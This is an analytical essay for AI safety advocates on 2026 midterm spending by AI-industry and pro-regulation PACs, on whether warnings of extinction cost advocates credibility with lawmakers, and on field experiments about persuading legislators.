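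Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, says most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Win rates also depend on when they are counted. Earlier in the year, CNBC found that every candidate Public First had backed except one had won, and that only one of Leading the Future's 28 had lost. In the general election, several of Public First's Republicans lost in a year when Democrats did well everywhere. Measuring the effect of the money would require knowing how each candidate would have done without it.

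The two networks also stayed out of most of the races where money might have decided the result. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. They had put $50.7 million into primaries. Their advertisements rarely mentioned AI, according to Political Bytes (2026), a site that summarizes political news. The ads discussed immigration and health care, so a candidate could win with the networks' help without any voter thinking about AI.

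How the winners act in office matters more to advocates. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Two of Public First's winners, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, had written major AI laws in their states before the group spent money on their races. Election spending may do more to bring people with such views to Congress than to change the minds of those already there.

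### The race Alex Bores lost

The most expensive test came in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on AI transparency, campaigned for independent safety testing of AI and a possible kill switch. He was the only candidate Leading the Future opposed. The group seems to have copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. That spending warned other politicians not to oppose the industry.

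Sources give very different totals for the race, mostly because they count different groups. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* lists the main spenders:

| Spender | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First's network | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by a cryptocurrency executive | For Bores | $3.3 million |
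| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and people linked to AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

The first two rows add up to the $21.3 million that Sledge gives for the two networks. Adding the next two brings the total to the $27 million that Transformer reports for all AI groups. Neither total includes Bloomberg. Scripps News attributes the $8 million spent against Bores to Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, so both names refer to the same spending. NDTV Profit gives $15 million for Public First, about $2 million more than the table, possibly because it used the group's own figures.

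Bores lost to Lasher by 35 percent to 39, with most votes counted, although AI groups had spent more than twice as much for him as against him. The loss is weak evidence that money for AI safety failed, because Lasher was always the favorite. The retiring congressman and the governor had both endorsed him, and Bloomberg's money roughly offset the advantage Bores had from AI groups. Bores also narrowed the gap from nine points in an April poll to four or less by May. His allies' advertisements or the national press coverage that followed Leading the Future's attacks may have helped, but one race isn't enough to separate their effects.

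The attack on Bores was a less effective warning to other politicians than Fairshake's attack on Brown. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies involved that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after his employees objected, and the group's only named Democratic donor also withdrew. Brown won in November, partly by campaigning against data centers.

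### What voters were angry about

By then the public had turned against the industry. In the exit poll NBC published, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centers. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear these voters more than the industry's money. This is good evidence for advocates who would rather organize than argue, since voters didn't need a briefing on superintelligence to oppose the industry.

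Polls differ on how much AI affected the vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that 1 percent named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of any option. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor." Both findings can be true, because someone who votes mainly on the economy but also cares about a nearby data center would be counted in the second figure but not the first. The NBC poll can't resolve the difference, because AI wasn't among the six answers to its question about the country's most important problem (Adevărul, *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*).

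Few of these voters seem to have been thinking about catastrophe. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey in which 65 percent of 1,000 adults opposed data centers in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Another 13 percent expressed general distrust of AI and the companies behind it, the closest of these answers to the advocates' concern.

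A member who wants to please these voters can oppose a construction permit. That may slow the industry a little, but the company can often build elsewhere, and the permit doesn't affect how anyone tests a dangerous model. ControlAI declines to support data center moratoriums for a similar reason. Some politicians did connect voters' concerns to the larger risks of AI. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, in his victory speech, attacked technology executives who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek panel that voters were angry because the world seemed to be "spinning faster and less and less in their control." An advocate could use that complaint to start a conversation about loss of control, but would still have to explain what kind of control they mean.

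### Relying on Anthropic

Much of Public First's money comes from an AI company, a problem the Center for AI Policy never had. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network. Scripps News puts the nonprofit's total at $80 million and says half of it came from Anthropic, which suggests the company gave again.

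Anthropic stipulates that its gifts can't pay for election work, but if the company pays for the nonprofit's staff and issue campaigns, more of other donors' money can go to elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own to the super PACs.

Opponents can then present a call for regulation as one company's attack on its competitors. Leading the Future's advertisements criticized Bores for his support from rival PACs, and a reader of Transformer's article wrote that Bores would have had more credibility without millions from Anthropic. A staffer could raise the same doubt about any advocate whose salary comes from this network. A group that needs Anthropic's money would also find it hard to campaign for the halt that MIRI and ControlAI want, because Anthropic, though it supports stricter rules, is itself building more powerful systems.

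### Becoming one party's cause

Political power in Washington usually involves ties to a party, and this may be the greater danger for advocates. A commenter on one of Green-Lowe's posts argued that such ties had already hurt them once. Advocates had worked with the Biden administration, which put some of their ideas into a 2023 executive order, and according to the commenter, that alone turned many Republicans against ideas they had hardly thought about before.

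Green-Lowe thought this opposition was shallow. The Republican staffers he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were mostly waiting to hear the Trump administration's position. But he agreed that the order had been a mistake. It made companies report the results of safety tests but didn't stop them from releasing models that did badly, and President Trump repealed it. The commenter still saw some value in the order because having to report a problem gives a company a reason to fix it.

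The 2026 results could repeat this on a larger scale. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats who won by running against the technology industry and now plan to use their majority against it. Senator Ed Markey promised the companies a huge number of subpoenas. Subpoenas could uncover a lot about safety failures, and a House majority can issue them without Republican help. But if Republicans come to see AI safety as part of a Democratic campaign against Republican donors, they will have a reason to vote against it whatever they think of the risk.

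Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded its opponents after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." A network that mainly wants to block strict rules needs only to keep 41 senators from voting to end debate, so the same amount of money achieves more for it than for its opponents.

Advocates do have Republicans to work with. In the August survey, 52 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. Public First backed Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, a Republican who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Green-Lowe's rule was to endorse only bills with cosponsors from both parties. An advocate who follows this rule will have fewer bills to support in a Democratic House but will learn early which ones have any chance in the Senate.

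## Does talk of extinction cost advocates credibility?

An advocate who tells a House staffer that AI could kill everyone may get a polite nod and never hear from the office again. Many advocates open with hacking or child safety to avoid this. Soares and ControlAI think this rarely happens and that most people who fear it have never tried speaking plainly. The two sides disagree about whether a warning of extinction makes policymakers trust a visitor less, and several kinds of critics think it should.

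### Threat inflation and false alarms

Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, has argued for years that people use fear to win support for regulating new technologies. In a 2013 law review article about the internet, he criticized "threat inflation," which means presenting a danger as greater than a disinterested look at the evidence would justify. People who appeal to fear typically describe a terrible outcome and offer one action that would prevent it. A frightened listener may forget to ask how likely the outcome is or what drawbacks the action has. Thierer has since made the same criticism of warnings about AI.

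Some advocates deserve to lose credibility. The line in Torres's cheat sheet that "even the floor is 10%" is false, and it exaggerates the threat even if the danger is real. Past panics about new technology give a staffer good reason to ask for more evidence, but they don't show that the warning about extinction is wrong. The heads of three leading AI companies have said they share the alarm, whereas in most past panics the people who made the technology did not.

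Advocates also worry about being seen as raising false alarms. After the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, the companies didn't pause and no catastrophe followed. The letter hadn't predicted one within six months, but a staffer who half remembers it may think it had. Giving a date makes this kind of misremembering more damaging. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its website, says that superintelligence could arrive before 2030. If it hasn't arrived by 2031, ControlAI can fairly reply that it only said "could," but the offices it briefed may remember only the year.

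Advocates can limit the damage to their credibility by asking for things that would be useful even after a false alarm, such as incident reports. They can also explain their forecasts when they make them. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent thinks it probably won't happen, so they won't have been wrong if it doesn't, but a staffer is unlikely to work that out alone several years later.

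### Warnings that might suit the companies

Another charge is that talk of extinction advertises AI companies' products by implying that they are very powerful, which may attract investors. Strict licensing rules would also be easier for a large company to meet than for a small competitor.

In a 2023 story about congressional fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, Politico quoted critics who feared that the fellows would focus lawmakers on distant dangers and on rules that favored the leading companies, some of which had ties to the foundation. A staffer who read the story might well distrust an advocate with the same funder. But that distrust comes from the funding, so it would apply equally to an advocate who talked only about deepfakes.

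President Trump has dismissed the warnings for nearly the opposite reason. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes his response after the heads of several AI companies supported slower development. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy," and called an AI takeover a "hoax." If regulation would bankrupt the companies, profit is an unlikely motive for their warnings.

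Which of these views is more accurate depends on the policy. A costly license might protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but a ban on superintelligence would end the project OpenAI's investors are funding. An advocate who wants a ban can therefore answer the charge more easily than one who wants a license.

The link to investment is also doubtful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting boom made more people worry about extinction. The paper also mentions that OpenAI used agreements to restrict what people could say about harms of every kind, which doesn't fit the theory that the company wants people to talk about extinction to distract them from everything else.

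### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing problems. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public judges such risks, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." It also describes a *Washington Post* article from the following week, in which critics said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research." According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and shouldn't distract policymakers from cyberattacks or child sexual exploitation, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

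This charge assumes that talk of extinction increases something, such as hype or the influence of technology executives, and that the increase draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions both assumptions. It accepts that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and promising to regulate themselves, but they could do that without mentioning extinction, as companies in other industries do.

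Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran the three experiments that the founder's essay on extinction messages cites. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 3,000 split between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

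The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

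So talk of extinction doesn't seem to make ordinary people forget about bias or lost jobs. Congress could still be different, because a committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments don't settle how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. But California passed laws on companion chatbots and on catastrophic risk in the same session, so one need not displace the other.

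### Four allies from 50 to 70 meetings

None of this shows how officials react when someone mentions extinction in a meeting. In 2023, Orpheus expected staffers to laugh at the idea as science fiction, but they didn't. Few had strong opinions, many could see how AI might threaten global security, and some said they were already worried about AI like Skynet, the system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

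Staffers have to be polite to visitors, so Orpheus and hath also discuss what the staffers did afterwards. Some introduced Orpheus to colleagues or shared drafts their offices were working on, and Orpheus met two members of Congress through these contacts. About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Orpheus counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help pass a bill.

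Four out of 50 to 70 is between 6 and 8 percent, but the share of staffers who took extinction seriously could be higher, because the count left out people without enough influence. A legislative correspondent, for example, could be very worried and still not be counted. Orpheus also thought that most of the trip's value came from finding these allies, so four might be enough for two months' work.

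The meetings are a poor test of how policymakers respond to blunt warnings. Orpheus had emailed technology staffers in bulk, describing the Center for AI Safety and its work on the accountability consultation, so those who replied had shown an interest in AI policy rather than in extinction. In the meetings, Orpheus cited the statement on extinction once it was public, but usually put loss of control in a longer list of dangers and rarely made it the main point. Orpheus would emphasize loss of control more another time, but also thinks some other advocates in Washington would lose "seriousness points" if they were completely direct, though Orpheus gives no example of this.

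### How ControlAI counts its successes

ControlAI's advisers do put extinction first. When they showed their UK statement to several staffers and MPs, all of them said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed this herself. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met and asked to sign had done so.

A year later there were 125 signatories. lgonza and a co-author, who assessed the campaign on the EA Forum, write that the signatories "came from 160+ meetings." 125 signatures from 160 meetings would be a rate of 78 percent, but they give a conversion rate of about 48.5 percent among politicians who met ControlAI and didn't already support the campaign. At that rate, 160 meetings with one politician each would produce about 78 signatures, so around 47 people must have signed by some other route, such as replying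 to an email.

The rise from one in three to nearly one in two may not mean the argument became more persuasive. If a third of the first 70 lawmakers signed, and 48.5 percent of all 160 did, then about 60 percent of the last 90 must have signed. By that time, García Martínez reports, supporters were introducing ControlAI to colleagues, and constituents were writing to their MPs. A lawmaker whose friend has already signed is easier to win over than one who answered a cold email. The two rates may also be defined slightly differently, since García Martínez doesn't say whether hers left out people who already supported the campaign.

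| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 from 50–70 meetings (US, 2023) | Staffers very concerned about extinction and well placed to help | Concerned staffers with less influence |
| 1 in 3 (UK, to May 2025) | Lawmakers who signed after a meeting and a clear request | Lawmakers who never agreed to meet |
| 48.5 percent (UK, to May 2026) | Lawmakers who signed after a meeting and hadn't supported the campaign before it | Lawmakers who never agreed to meet, and anyone who signed without a meeting |
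| 125 (UK, to May 2026) | Everyone who signed, by any route | How many people ControlAI asked |
| 18 members and over 90 offices (US, to spring 2026) | Briefings held | Whether anyone agreed |

Both UK rates cover only people who accepted a meeting. Parliamentarians who thought the subject ridiculous could ignore the invitation, and neither rate includes those who did. This omission matters because talk of extinction would damage an advocate's credibility most with them.

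lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose this and invite criticism. They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and concluded that it was among the fastest. That depends on whom one counts. About 46 of the 125 signatories are MPs, and the rest sit in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI needed 16 months for roughly half as many. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and an issue that every MP already understood, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for about three full-time advisers.

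But the comparison can't show whether talk of extinction helped or hurt. To test that, advocates would have had to give some of the parliamentarians a different pitch, perhaps about cyberattacks, and then make the same request. 60 percent of that group might have signed, or only 20 percent.

### How much a signature costs

lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as a demanding one. In some ways it is quite easy to accept. Signers don't have to predict extinction themselves, and the statement asks the government only to keep its own promise of regulation, so an MP from the governing party can sign without opposing party policy. Members of the Lords don't have to face voters at all.

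Fewer lawmakers have taken steps that would be harder to explain away than signing. Miotti and colleagues counted 21 public declarations about extinction or superintelligence by UK lawmakers whom ControlAI had briefed. In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that ControlAI helped draft. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. These lower numbers suggest that 125 is a poor estimate of how many would vote for a ban. They don't show that lawmakers regretted signing, because any campaign loses people as it asks for more.

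Most signatories are backbenchers, who hold no government post and have less power to act than ministers. lgonza and a co-author searched government disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, but only about one with ControlAI. The department responsible for AI held 314 of the industry's meetings and none with ControlAI. ControlAI had concentrated on Parliament, and ministers meet companies for many reasons, so the gap isn't evidence that ministers shut ControlAI out for talking about extinction. But a method that works on backbenchers might still fail with ministers, who would have to answer for the consequences of a ban.

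At least one minister has used similar language without a petition prompting him. García Martínez quotes Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state for technology, telling a security conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic." Kyle didn't mention extinction, and he cited an international scientific report rather than a campaign group.

Even with these limits, the UK results disprove the prediction that no lawmaker would sign a statement containing the word "extinction." They also show that an organization can lead with extinction and still get meetings, introductions and help with an amendment. A House of Lords committee had called such fears exaggerated, but the House has since held two debates on superintelligence and extinction.

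### Briefings in Congress

Torres's cheat sheet calls García Martínez's UK briefings "congressional," but the parliamentarians in those briefings could decide for themselves whether to sign. Even a convinced staffer can't sign for a member of Congress, so the UK rates have no direct equivalent in most Washington meetings.

ControlAI says it has briefed 18 members of Congress, about 3 percent of the total, and more than 90 congressional offices. Miotti and colleagues say about one employee did this in five months, but lgonza and a co-author give the same numbers for about nine months. The longer period would make each employee little more than half as productive, which matters to a donor deciding how many employees to fund.

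Neither source says how many of the 18 agreed with what they heard. ControlAI's front page lists more than 125 supporters in the UK and over 30 in Canada, but for the United States it mentions only briefings. The Canadian figure is some evidence that the method works outside Britain. One employee in Canada had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. If most of the Canadian supporters were among those 100, the rate was close to the one in three that García Martínez reported in her first months. But Canada's parliament is modeled on Britain's and is not much like Congress.

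When ControlAI began its campaign, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, according to lgonza and the co-author. In July 2026 he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, so signing evidently hadn't stopped a member of the other party from working with him. But Lieu also has a degree in computer science and had worked on technology for years, so colleagues had other reasons to take him seriously.

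### How people react to a frightening text

Survey experiments can supply the comparison group that the meetings lack, though almost all of them use ordinary members of the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their views before and after they read a packet of articles, mainly to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model "thinks," affects readers' views. The wording made little or no difference to the 718 people who read those packets.

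Another 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues included this "Doomsday" packet to check that a single reading could change anyone's mind. It changed participants' views substantially, so they didn't simply dismiss the warning as hysterical. But they were paid to read several pages closely, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. A staffer between meetings won't read that carefully. No group read an equally alarming packet about hacking or jobs, so the result doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe persuade people better than warnings about other dangers.

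People who already know the subject seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts read short texts on AI safety. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Most staffers know much less than these experts and may be easier to persuade, but a committee aide who has attended a dozen industry briefings might react more like the experts.

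Polls also suggest that the word "extinction" doesn't put most voters off. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters from July 2023, in which 70 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. Congressional offices hire a lot of recent graduates, so a staffer may be more skeptical than the voters the member represents. But the surveys took place a year apart, and students from one university are a very small part of the pool these offices hire from.

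These findings can be reconciled with the message tests in which extinction came last, because the studies asked different questions. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether people became more worried after reading about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which of several messages people found most compelling, and Social Change Lab asked what people would be willing to do. A message can make people somewhat more worried, seem less compelling than one about their children, and leave them with no idea how to act. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

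### Trust after the meeting

None of these experiments measured whether people trusted the writer less afterwards. A staffer could become more worried about AI but still decide that the visitor is too extreme to introduce to the member. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that surveys on AI have covered political elites less often than the public and AI experts.

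Whether talk of extinction hurts advocates' credibility probably depends on who is speaking. Conservatives in Engagious' groups weren't persuaded by warnings from technology executives. But Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Senator Ted Cruz, an earlier critic of AI regulation, called the danger "scary stuff" in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. An insider who has just resigned is hard to accuse of advertising. The same warning from an unknown 25-year-old at an advocacy group could get a different reaction.

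Whether talk of extinction hurts an advocate's credibility may also depend on what else the advocate needs from the office. ControlAI wants only policies that address extinction, so it loses little if a staffer decides not to consult it about chatbots. A think tank that advises the same staffer on export controls and government procurement has more to lose. Before the 2023 meetings, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Several encouraged the meetings, but one fairly prominent person asked Orpheus not to go. The vast majority of the people Orpheus asked had never talked to congressional staffers, so their advice is weak evidence of how staffers react.

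Advocates can keep their credibility with officials and still make things worse. A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* argues that warnings about AI led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that raising governments' awareness could backfire too. An official who accepts that superintelligence would be immensely powerful may conclude that America has to build it before China does. Advocates who explain how powerful the technology could be therefore also need to explain why its owner might not control it.

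Researchers could measure the effect on trust by randomly sending congressional offices one of two briefing requests, identical except that one opens with extinction and the other with hacking. Counting replies would show which opening gets more meetings. A month later, the same sender could offer every office help with an unrelated AI bill. If the offices that had read about extinction accepted less often, mentioning it would have lost the sender some credibility. The study would need many offices to detect a modest difference.

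## What experiments show about persuading legislators

Political scientists have run field experiments that compare legislators who receive a message with legislators who don't, a comparison that ControlAI's campaign lacked. They choose the recipients at random, so a large gap in later behavior between the two groups probably comes from the message. The messages have covered subjects such as bullying, veterans and student aid, and at least one experiment was about AI.

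### Emails about AI to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only introduced the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The researchers counted how many offices clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar.

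Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the plain introduction, and stories raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two work equally well. Both increases are relative, so a response rate of 5 percent would rise to 6.4 percent with expert information or 6.7 percent with stories.

The ethical frame did as well as the economic one. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this was true whatever the legislator's party, so advocates shouldn't assume that Republicans will listen only to arguments about beating China. But neither frame covered extinction or loss of control, and a staffer who clicks on a link doesn't necessarily agree with the message. Offices also responded more in states that hadn't yet legislated on AI. Fewer states are in that position now, so the same emails might get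 less attention today.

A story can get a legislator's attention and still reduce support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can make state legislators less supportive of childcare policies. Whose story it is also seems to matter. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomized trials at Penn State, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails about substance use research sent to federal and state policymakers who had already championed the subject. When senders described their own experience of substance use, or why they studied it, more recipients clicked on the fact sheet. When senders told someone else's story, fewer recipients opened the email, replied or clicked.

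Elizabeth Long, who led the research, suspects that policymakers find a story inauthentic when it isn't the teller's own. The Williams story was also someone else's, but most legislators in 2021 knew little about AI, while the Penn State team wrote to people who already cared about its subject. The trials are mild evidence that it helps advocates to open with their own reason for working on AI. A former employee of an AI company can also explain why they left.

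### Information and who brings it

Getting a legislator to take a public position is harder than getting a click. In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer used field experiments to study how legislators learn from staff briefings, colleagues and group discussion. He says in a Niskanen Center interview, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, that he worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and met about 75 legislators to brief them on bills. Fewer than 10 percent of legislators there normally cosponsored a given veterans' bill, and a briefing raised that share by about five percentage points.

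Those figures appear in Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), *The Limits of Lobbying*, which reports four more experiments, this time with lobbyists. The first covered 81 members of a Southern state's lower house and 16 veterans' bills. An advocate who was a disabled veteran briefed some members in person on four bills each. He knew the legislature well and had interviewed some members on his public access television show. A nonpartisan staffer gave other members the same kind of briefing. Members cosponsored bills 16.3 percent of the time without a briefing, 13.5 percent after the advocate's and 26.7 percent after the staffer's.

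After Camp and colleagues adjusted for the popularity of the bills, the staffer's estimated effect was 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the true effect could be zero. Before the adjustment, the staffer's effect appeared to be 10.4 points and the advocate appeared to have none, but by chance the staffer had received more of the bills that were popular anyway. The advocate's estimate was −1.2 points, with an interval from about −5 to +3.

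Camp and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. The estimates for the advocate and the staffer are only about five points apart, and the uncertainty in that gap is nearly as large as the gap itself. Because the experiment used only one advocate and one staffer, the difference could also come from the two people rather than their jobs. The conclusion is still plausible, and the staffer's result fits Zelizer's earlier one.

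The other three experiments took place in a Northern state and involved money for higher education. In two of them, a college's lobbyist emailed nearly every legislator to ask for a supportive tweet about each of two programs. For one of the programs, chosen at random, the legislator also received a one-page research summary. In the first year, legislators tweeted support in 3 of 210 cases with the summary and 6 of 210 without it. The next year, they did so in 5 of 206 cases with the summary and 7 of 206 without it. In the fourth experiment, the president of a trade association emailed half the legislators about student aid, and nobody in either half tweeted.

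Almost nobody tweeted, so these three experiments reveal little about lobbying in general. They do suggest that emailing a one-page summary won't achieve much by itself. Wagstaff and Orpheus both recommend such a summary, but they also stress using it in a meeting. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying legislators' staffers raised the legislators' public support by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol.

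All four experiments also concerned bills and budget items that were nearly final. An advocate may have more influence earlier, when an office is still deciding what to write. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) estimated that lobbying had a modest effect on congressional roll-call votes about the environment, health care, immigration and trade. The study is observational and uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for contact with lobbyists, so the effect of money is hard to separate from the effect of argument.

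### A trial with 96 congressional offices

The best experiment on giving Congress information, *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021), tested a program that connected congressional offices with researchers and involved no lobbying. It randomly assigned 96 offices either to join the program or to receive publicly available research on children and families. In the program, trained staff first asked each office what it was working on and what it needed to know, then introduced researchers who could help and who had practiced explaining their work to policymakers.

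After about six months, staffers in the program rated research 7 percent more useful for understanding an issue than the other staffers did (p = 0.04). They didn't rate it more useful for deciding on a policy or defending one. Their offices introduced no more bills on children and families, but 23 percent more of them introduced a bill that referred to research.

This fits the advice to ask an office about its work before pitching anything. It is less clear that the program changed anyone's mind, because offices could ask the researchers to review or supply text for a bill, and a researcher who drafts a paragraph will probably mention research in it. Crowley and colleagues also didn't measure whether the bills were better or more likely to pass. An earlier pilot hadn't provided enough evidence that the program worked, according to *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers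 and Policymakers Together* in Issues in Science and Technology.

AI safety groups could copy most of this program without lobbying, as long as they expressed no view on specific bills. It would suit a group that can offer several kinds of expertise. ControlAI would find it harder to adapt because its staff try to discuss only extinction, and an office asked what it needs may want help with another subject, such as chatbots.

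### Colleagues

Legislators also learn from each other. In two experiments, Zelizer gave randomly chosen members of a state legislature information about bills and then looked at the colleagues they talked to. PoliSciData's summary, *Cue-Taking Persists Late in Policy Debates*, reports that the information spread to those colleagues and changed their positions, even late in the process.

This supports ControlAI's hope that each supporter will help recruit the next. It also suggests that advocates should look for the member others already consult about technology, such as Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree. But Zelizer's experiments used information about ordinary bills. A member can tell a colleague in one sentence what a veterans' tax break would cost, but may not be able to relay the case for extinction risk accurately.

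### Constituents

The largest effects on votes come from constituents. Daniel Bergan tested emails in New Hampshire and phone calls in Michigan. In the New Hampshire experiment, published in 2009, an average of about three emails per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 percentage points, according to the EA Forum essay *Writing your representatives*.

*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes an experiment that Bergan and Rick Cole ran in Michigan during a 2011 campaign for an anti-bullying bill. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm immediately connected those who agreed to their legislator's office. Each legislator was meant to get 22, 33 or 65 calls, except those in the control group, who got none from the campaign. Legislators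 who got calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, regardless of their party or how competitive their district was.

Legislators in the 65-call group were no more supportive than those in the 22-call group. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls is enough to influence them. He warns that calls would probably matter less on a more prominent and polarizing issue. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Michigan has only 148 state legislators, and in a trial that small, an estimate has to be fairly large to reach statistical significance, so significant results tend to overstate the effect.

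Sending more emails may even do harm. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which more messages made no difference to their responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on less prominent ones. Its explanation is that emails are now so easy to generate that a full inbox no longer shows that voters care, so legislators consider whether they trust the sender instead. This is hard to reconcile with the New Hampshire result, but emails were less routine when Bergan ran that experiment, and the survey measured what legislators said rather than how they voted. In *Contacting your legislator?*, Bergan (2023) advises constituents to cite their sources if they want legislators to listen.

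Constituents can also influence a vote without contacting their legislators. In 2008, researchers surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Some legislators evidently don't know what voters think and will act on good information about it.

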